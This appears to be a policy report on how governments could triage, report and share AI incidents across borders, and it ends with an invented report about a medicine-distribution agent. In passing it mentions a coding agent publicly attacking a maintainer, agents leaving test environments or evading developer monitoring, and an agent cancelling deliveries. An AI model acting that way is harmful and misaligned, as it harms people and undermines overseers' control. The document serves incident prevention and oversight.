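Assessors work through the criteria in order and reach one of three results. They "escalate" an incident that meets an immediate trigger, or that causes severe harm and needs international coordination to contain. They issue an "alert", which means they share information or offer help, after a revealing near miss or a less severe incident that matters to other countries. They "discard" the rest, which means only that no international response is necessary.

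Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely establish it at the start. The omission suits an urgent channel well. In the Chinese port example, Washington could warn Beijing about an escaped agent without first proving that nobody had sent it.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. They asked what evidence had been available at different times, and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

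| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Researchers entered an exposed database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
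| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of serious mental distress | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user's violent conversations before he or she carried out a school shooting | Discard |
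| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news | Escalate |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data | Escalate |

The five escalated incidents show that two countries would need more than one channel. Three of them were allegedly the work of people linked to the Chinese or Russian state. The United States would gain little by warning Beijing about hackers it suspected Beijing of supporting, but it should warn the other countries the hackers had targeted. The eight criteria help officials decide whether to send a warning, but not which governments to warn. Officials also need sources besides developers. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected some state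 influence campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems.

The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the criteria. The assessors discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so they never reached the immediate trigger for weapons. If police found a poison laboratory and suspected that a widely available model had supplied the instructions, other countries would want to know before investigators had finished analysing the suspects' computers. Issuing a provisional alert would be more sensible than discarding the case.

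Two of the escalations also depend on a generous reading of the severity scale. Under the scale's numerical descriptions, Grok's images and the distress of ChatGPT users reached level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any. The assessors escalated both cases because the combined harm seemed severe, though they acknowledged that the scale has no method for combining categories. A team that followed the scale strictly might have issued only alerts.

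Gomez and colleagues concede that ten incidents are too few to represent every kind of risk. Other assessors might also judge the same incidents differently, and there is no independent list of correct answers to check them against. The five escalations, two alerts and three discards therefore show how the criteria work in practice but do not measure their accuracy. A stronger test would compare the decisions of separate teams in several countries, each given only the evidence available in the first few hours.

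### Four faults in European and Californian rules

The same study identifies four faults in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 that could cause officials to miss incidents or hear of them too late.

A developer can discover that someone has stolen its model's weights without seeing what the thieves do with them. Gomez and colleagues argue for giving a warning before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences.

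The paper's account of the law needs two corrections. According to the paper, a theft of weights counts under SB 53 if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but the section it cites, 1107, is part of the law's whistleblower protections. The definition that governs developers' reports to the state covers only death and bodily injury, so the problem is worse in California than the paper suggests. It is less serious in the EU, at least for developers that have signed the Code of Practice, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights whether or not anyone has been harmed.

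Judging each incident alone can understate the harm that many incidents do together. One sexualised image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while millions of them together might rate 4 or 5. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on computer failures in finance, banks must combine incidents that share a root cause. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has an equivalent rule, although the AI Act shortens the reporting deadline when one company's unlawful practice harms people in at least three member states.

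Some reporting thresholds are impractical, and others are too high. A developer's staff cannot easily determine from their own data whether a model has infringed a law that protects fundamental rights. SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users but reaches neither figure. Those figures do not apply to every category of incident, so a loss of control that injured one person would still be reportable.

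The EU's finance rules assess an incident by several measures, such as whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, affects at least two member states or costs more than €100,000. An official could check most of these in an afternoon, but the thresholds are too low to justify warning another government.

**Treating a continuing problem as an event.** Distress among chatbot users has no clear beginning or end and occurs in many countries, so a rule that required a warning whenever such harm existed would require one every day. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and respond when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would be difficult at first because nobody has reliable baselines and a few developers hold most of the data. But governments could then use the urgent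 channel for sudden rises, such as one after an update, and leave the usual level of harm to routine reports.

### How health and nuclear rules decide when to warn

Governments already have binding rules on warning each other about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. The World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations* (2005) apply to nearly every country. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) has fewer members, but they include the United States and China.

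| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A listed disease, or "yes" to at least two of four questions | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety |
| Must harm have occurred? | No | No |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the country assesses the event | "Forthwith" |
| Recipient | The World Health Organization | Countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
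| Contact | A national office, reachable at all times | A national contact point, reachable at all times |

The health regulations require notification of even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and human influenza caused by a new subtype. Gomez and colleagues model their immediate triggers on this list but omit polio. They also say the influenza entry requires human transmission, but one person who caught a new subtype from a bird would be enough.

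For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must send a notification.

These questions would work fairly well for AI. The breach of Hugging Face was unusual, and agents with internet access could easily have attacked companies in other countries, so it would have qualified on those two grounds alone. The 20 visa applications that one of Anthropic's models submitted were also unusual, but they would not have qualified because they did little damage, were unlikely to spread and gave other countries no obvious reason to restrict anything. Officials could have decided both cases without putting a number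 on the harm.

The nuclear convention has a simpler test because its drafters were concerned with one kind of danger. They wrote it after the Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff first suspected that their own plant was the source. The Soviet government publicly admitted the accident only that evening, almost three days after the explosion. By then, other countries had lost time they could have used to test milk and advise people on what to eat. The convention opened for signature five months later.

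Radiation revealed the accident at Chernobyl, but a stolen AI model might leave no trace abroad until someone used it, so governments have a better chance of hiding an AI incident. The health regulations partly address this problem by letting the World Health Organization act on information from other sources and ask a country to verify it. The country must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. The United States and China could adopt the same rule for their channel without creating an international body. A government might still reply falsely, but the deadline would make it harder to stay silent while deciding what to admit.

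Neither agreement penalises a government that warns late, so both rely largely on governments' concern for their reputation and their wish to receive warnings themselves.

### Military systems

Military exemptions would keep some of the most dangerous failures out of any warning channel. Gomez and colleagues propose no exemptions themselves, but their second criterion follows those already in law, so they excluded the Israeli targeting systems without assessing the harm. The EU AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

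The American and Chinese texts do not state whether their channel covers military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs separately says that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. With two channels, a warning could fail to reach people who need it. Suppose a Chinese naval drone turns towards an American ship because of a flaw in the commercial model that controls it. Officers on the military line could explain that the drone had malfunctioned, but they might not think to warn factories in both countries that use the same model. The civilian officials who could warn those factories might never hear about the drone.

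Armed forces have good reason to keep flaws in their weapons secret, since an enemy could exploit them. The nuclear convention offers one compromise, covering accidents at any reactor, including military ones, but letting countries decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have declared that they intend to report those too. An agreement on AI could require a warning when a military failure reveals a flaw in a model that civilians also use, and let each government decide whether to report other military failures. The warning could describe the flaw without identifying the weapon involved.

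## Designing a shared system for AI incident reports

Most AI incidents do not justify an urgent warning to another government, but developers and regulators abroad could still learn from them. This learning requires a slower system that collects reports, investigates some and passes on the lessons. Researchers and companies have proposed several such systems, mostly for a single country or a group of friendly countries.

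### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table lists the options they give for each, along with one combination that would suit learning across borders.

| Choice | Options | A combination for cross-border learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Anyone may report to a national body, and national bodies report to each other |
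| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, with less detail on security |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm and near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for severe incidents and a few kinds of near miss, otherwise voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing with other bodies, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing, followed by a reply from each recipient |

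A "situation" arises when a hazard meets the outside world, for example when a company gives access to its live data to a coding agent that tends to delete files.

This combination leaves punishment to each country's laws. A shared system that also punished companies would give them a reason to tell other countries as little as possible.

### What nine industries can show

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. In eight, they found reporting systems that went beyond independent databases like those AI researchers rely on.

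Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so they could not compare these with similar industries that lacked it. They did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they mostly left out security incidents. All nine of their cases come from one country, so they are weak evidence of whether governments would share reports with each other.

The cases are better evidence of which arrangements are workable, but an arrangement that works in one industry can fail in another. When the railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system, few companies joined, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's system would suit AI either. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to reveal how they train their models. Labour unions help to run some of the aviation programmes but barely exist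 in the AI industry.

### Who reports, and which events

In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI users behave similarly, the firms that build products on a model will hear about most failures first. A shared system should therefore require those firms to pass serious complaints to the model's developer. The EU AI Act requires this only for high-risk systems.

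Like AI systems, pesticides pass through many hands and harm people far from the manufacturer. In the United States, reports of that harm come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. Having so many channels can confuse the people reporting. The US Coast Guard runs a single National Response Center that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each one to the right agency. Without such a centre for cybersecurity, the United States had at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies by 2023, some of them duplicates.

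A single national contact for AI incidents would also help foreign governments, which would otherwise have to deal with state offices in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield as well as Washington. Congress could go further and set one national standard for reporting incidents, as the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would do (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But the House has been slow to act on AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

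The proposals differ most on near misses. GovAI wants to require companies to report them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, prefers voluntary channels. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, it argues that broad compulsory rules would bury the important reports and discourage companies from sharing early warning signs.

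The Forum's preference is unsurprising, since its members would have to comply with such rules, but regulators could indeed receive thousands of trivial reports. However, the events of 2026 showed how little some companies disclose until outsiders find out. It seems best to require reports only for a short list of cases, such as an agent leaving its test environment or evading its developer's monitoring. Companies could report other near misses voluntarily.

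Such a list needs precise wording because companies exploit loopholes. According to the study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in some American states when they closed the loophole for encrypted data stolen together with its key.

A voluntary system has to give developers a reason to take part. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, suggests a deposit that developers would pay before joining and get back in instalments for as long as they participated in good faith. This might keep members from leaving, but it could also discourage developers from joining.

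### Safe harbours and confidentiality

A candid report can become evidence against the company that filed it. Hoefer points out that such a report may record when the company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew.

Three kinds of safe harbour would address different fears. One would keep a report out of lawsuits, another would stop a regulator from basing a fine on it, and a third would exempt companies from competition law when they exchange safety information with rivals. IAPS proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. The recommendations in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a December 2025 expert meeting published by the non-profit The Future Society, include the exemption from competition law.

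Safe harbours could shield negligent companies from claims by the people they have harmed. A narrow safe harbour would avoid most of this problem by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. If an agent emptied a customer's bank account, her lawyers could not quote the company's report, but a court could still order the company to hand over its activity logs. The protection should also exclude false reports and deliberate misconduct, as aviation's immunity does.

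It is uncertain how much more companies would report if their reports were protected from legal discovery. In one survey of health care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports with that protection. But the survey measured only what physicians said they would do, and companies may respond differently because they have shareholders and much larger potential liabilities.

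India may provide better evidence. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, India's guidelines describe a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. If companies report much more to it than to similar systems with penalties, that would be a good argument for safe harbours elsewhere.

Wei and Heim also mention the risk that companies afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records. A safe harbour should therefore apply only to companies that preserve the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that in 2025 Anthropic normally stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A foreign regulator that received a report six weeks after an accident might find that the logs it needed were already gone.

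A safe harbour in one country does not bind another. The EU's AI Office could investigate a company because of a report that American law protected, and a Brazilian court could admit the same report as evidence. Governments could promise each other not to impose fines based on reports received through the exchange, but they would still need to be free to act on the danger itself, for example by ordering a hospital to disconnect a faulty agent. Until they make such a promise, the sender has to remove the details that would be most useful to a prosecutor.

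Collecting reporters' names and then removing them is usually better than never collecting them. If reports are anonymous even to the body that receives them, its staff cannot ask follow-up questions. Under a confidential system, the staff know who filed each report but do not tell anyone else.

### Who holds the reports, and who investigates

Companies generally trust a body more if it cannot fine them. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes have a reason not to look for incidents, because a long list of failures can make regulators look bad too.

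The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up are promising candidates to receive incident reports because they have technical staff and usually no power to punish. The Future Society warns that the regulators who can force a company to act often lack this expertise and have few formal links to the institutes. To address this, an institute could keep a company's name confidential while the company fixes the fault, but alert the regulator if the fault is not fixed by an agreed date.

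The October US federal guidance recommends that developers analyse the root cause of an incident themselves and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, go further and propose an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. GovAI also recommends independent investigations. It wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it, both of which would make investigations easier. When agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website, better tracing could have shown which models were involved.

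Reports are of little use if nobody has to act on them. GovAI's proposal would require developers to write a plan for fixing each failure, include follow-up to confirm that they carried it out, and ensure that the rest of the industry learned from it. A cross-border system could also require recipients to reply within a set time, stating whether they use the affected product and what they have changed.

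### How the main proposals compare

GovAI's seven recommendations, written by Zaheed Kara, are the most closely tied to recent AI failures. They would:

1. make near misses reportable;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of serious cases;
4. make agents easier to trace;
5. specify which data developers must keep;
6. test safe harbours for candid, early reports;
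7. require developers to plan repairs, with follow-up and sharing of lessons across the industry.

They would greatly improve what the American states and the EU know about their own incidents. Many of the lessons shared across the industry would probably reach other countries too, because the largest developers operate in many countries.

Dixon and Frase proposed a hybrid system for the United States two years earlier, before any state had passed a law on frontier AI incidents. It would combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports on events outside the compulsory rules, and reports from the public. They call it "federated" because a single authority, such as the federal government, would set minimum requirements for various agencies and organisations to adapt. They do not mean a union of equal national systems. They also propose automatic recording, like an aircraft's flight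 recorder, which could take a snapshot of a model's technical data during an incident.

The Future Society's recommendations are the most international. They came from a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the law that met in London in 2025. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. National systems could exchange information without identical rules, and a network of AI safety institutes would help write the technical standards. The Future Society says these ideas had notable support among participants but were not a consensus. They are therefore weak evidence of what governments would accept.

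Developers already have their own exchange. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements in its first year but gives no examples, and in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the exchange was being used. An accidental deletion might count as a vulnerability, but the Forum's examples all involve people attacking or manipulating models.

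The Forum also argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. This is reasonable as long as sharing does not remove an existing duty either. Otherwise a company could tell its competitors about a serious incident and claim that it no longer had to tell the government.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a dedicated centre that could exchange incident details after removing names, combining cases or restricting access. The Future Society makes a similar suggestion. Both proposals draw on cybersecurity, where companies in an industry share warnings through such centres.

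| Proposal | Who would take part | Could it include China? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI | American states and the EU | Only if China wrote similar duties into its own law |
| Dixon and Frase | The United States | Only as a model for a separate Chinese system |
| The Future Society | Linked national systems | Yes in principle, but China was not a founding member of the institutes' network |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American developers so far | Only if the Forum admitted Chinese developers and both governments allowed it |

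The Forum hopes to admit more frontier developers and is exploring exchanges with governments. For a Chinese company, joining would be easier than sending reports to the AI Office, because the Forum is not a foreign authority. China's other controls on exporting data would still apply, and American officials might object to telling a Chinese competitor about dangerous capabilities.

### Three ways to connect countries

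Governments could put all their reports in one global database. They could instead keep national systems that use a common template, such as the OECD's, and exchange reports when they need to. Or they could send each other a few alerts without sensitive details.

| | Global database | National systems with a common template | Small exchange of alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secrets | Hard to protect, because many countries can search the reports | Full reports stay at home | Few to reveal |
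| Security-sensitive detail | One break-in could expose every country's reports | One break-in exposes one country's reports | The sender can wait until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Lawsuits | Lawyers in many countries would seek access | Depends on each country's law | Less evidence to obtain |
| Political misuse | Governments could use the totals to rank rivals | Governments could withhold embarrassing reports | Governments could choose alerts that embarrass rivals |
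| Cost | High: translation, checking and removing duplicates | High for countries that must build a system | Low: a few staff and a secure connection |
| Finding patterns | Best | Good if countries compare reports regularly | Worst |

Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, propose a detailed design for a global database limited to incidents involving AI in financial trading. Only regulators would file reports, and only if an AI-driven trade moved a price by more than 5% or trading volume deviated by more than 20% from its 30-day average. To protect trade secrets, the 15 compulsory fields express prices and volumes as percentages and leave out dates and times. China could take part if its financial regulators agreed to file.

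Leaving out every date is probably a mistake. Without dates, analysts could not tell whether two regulators had reported the same crash, or whether several banks' systems had failed in the same minute, the kind of shared danger the database is supposed to reveal. Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents. The test shows that software can find patterns in such data, but not whether regulators would file reports or whether a rival could identify the bank in a report.

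The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have their own reporting system before they join its incident system for nuclear power, so that national officials can filter out cases with no wider lesson. A similar rule for AI would improve the quality of reports but exclude many poorer countries at first. The Future Society recommends funding the staff and systems these countries would need.

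Suppose the United States, the EU and China each collect 2,000 AI incident reports a year and send the most instructive 2% to the other two. Each would receive 80 alerts a year, which a small team could read carefully, while a global database would give each of them 4,000 foreign reports. However, the smaller exchange could miss a flaw that caused a single minor failure in each place, because all three teams might leave it out of their alerts.

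Confidentiality agreements also become harder to arrange as an exchange grows. If every pair of members needs its own agreement, n members need n(n − 1)/2 of them. Three governments would need three, while the 27 participants in the medical device exchange would need 351. A larger AI exchange should therefore start with a single agreement that every member signs.

A small exchange of alerts is the most realistic start for the United States, the EU and China because it requires the least trust. If the alerts used the same fields as national reports, the three could later share more without redesigning the system. Governments could still misuse alerts for political ends, for example by sending one about a rival's best-known developer just before trade talks. An agreement could forbid members to publish an alert without the sender's consent and let the developer's home government add a reply,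 but no rule would prevent governments from choosing which incidents to leave unreported.

### The case for keeping national rules different

Governments can exchange reports without identical reporting laws. Some experts at the Athens Roundtable doubted that identical practices were achievable, since countries differ in the risks they tolerate, their institutions and their relations with each other.

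The rules also differ in which failures they cover. China's thresholds include transport disruptions that the AI Act does not cover, and its incident rules omit discrimination in hiring, which the AI Act covers. If the three governments negotiated a single definition, it might cover only the few events that all of them already cared about. New York's legislators lost most of their near-miss rules when they adopted California's definition.

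Variety also lets governments learn which rules work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* contrasts India's penalty-free database with South Korean guidance for financial firms, which requires a report even if there is only concern that an incident may occur. After a few years, researchers could compare what each approach produced, which would be impossible if both countries had copied one international rule in 2026.

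Variety among national rules causes confusion and extra work. The same survey found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents whose deadlines it could not compare. Other experts at the roundtable warned that companies may also move risky work to places with weak rules.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that countries must eventually reconcile their definitions, because these determine what companies have to do, but that several classification schemes can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. Even with different definitions, people could learn from individual cases if each report stated which rule it came under. A developer can learn from a Chinese report of a transport failure without knowing whether the failure would count as a serious incident in Europe. Comparing countries' totals, however, would require common definitions.

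Countries could still agree on what every national system should include. The criteria that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses to assess governments would be a good basis: an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing information, and published records of actual cases.

### A minimal report on an invented failure

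Suppose that in March 2027 a Finnish medicine distributor asks an AI agent to cancel duplicate deliveries. The agent requests the current orders from the inventory software, which is overloaded with requests and returns an empty list instead of an error. The agent concludes that no pharmacy is waiting for anything and cancels 1,140 deliveries. An automatic alert goes out within minutes, but nobody reads it for four hours. Staff restore the deliveries that evening, and no patient appears to have suffered.

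The AI Act would probably not require a report, but the distributor sends one voluntarily to a national body. That body keeps the full version and prepares a shorter one for other countries.

| Field | Full report | Version sent abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and stage | FI-118, second update | Unchanged |
| Legal basis | Voluntary report | Unchanged |
| Date and duration | 9 March 2027, 09:12 to 18:40 | March 2027, about nine hours; exact times removed |
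| Organisations | The distributor, the agent's supplier and 62 pharmacies | "Medicine distributor, Europe"; all names removed |
| Model | Developer, model name and exact version | Unchanged |
| Agent software | Product, version and customer's settings | Product and version; settings removed |
| Tools and permissions | Inventory software and version; network addresses; permission to cancel any number of orders without approval | Software, version and permission; addresses removed |
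| Events | Full instructions, activity log and the agent's written reasoning | Short summary; instructions, log and reasoning removed |
| Harm | 1,140 deliveries cancelled; €84,000 lost; no known injuries | About 1,000 deliveries cancelled; no known injuries; financial loss removed |
| Exposure | 48,210 similar tasks in three months | Between 10,000 and 100,000 similar tasks; exact figure removed |
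| Cause | The software returned an empty list instead of an error, and the agent accepted it; investigators reproduced the failure in 31 of 50 attempts | Unchanged |
| Human response | Names, messages and what each manager knew; alert unread for four hours | Alert unread for four hours; the rest removed |
| Repair | The software now returns an error; a person must approve more than 20 cancellations | Unchanged |
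| Who should check | Anyone whose agent can act on an empty response from another program | Unchanged |
| Evidence | Location of the complete logs and a copy of the agent, kept for two years | Contact for questions; location removed |
| Conditions of use | Safety improvements only | Safety improvements only; no publication without consent; reply within 60 days |

The model's name and version are the hardest items to agree on. Its developer may argue that the inventory software was at fault and that naming the model will damage its reputation. But without the name, other users of the model could not tell whether the report concerned them. The incident's month and approximate duration reveal little and help officials avoid counting it twice if another country also reports it.

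If an attacker had caused the failure by hiding a command in an order form, the sender would also leave the exact command out of the report until the developer had a defence against it.

A Brazilian distributor that used a different model and software could still learn from the shorter version. Its engineers could test whether their own agent started cancelling orders when their inventory software returned an empty list.
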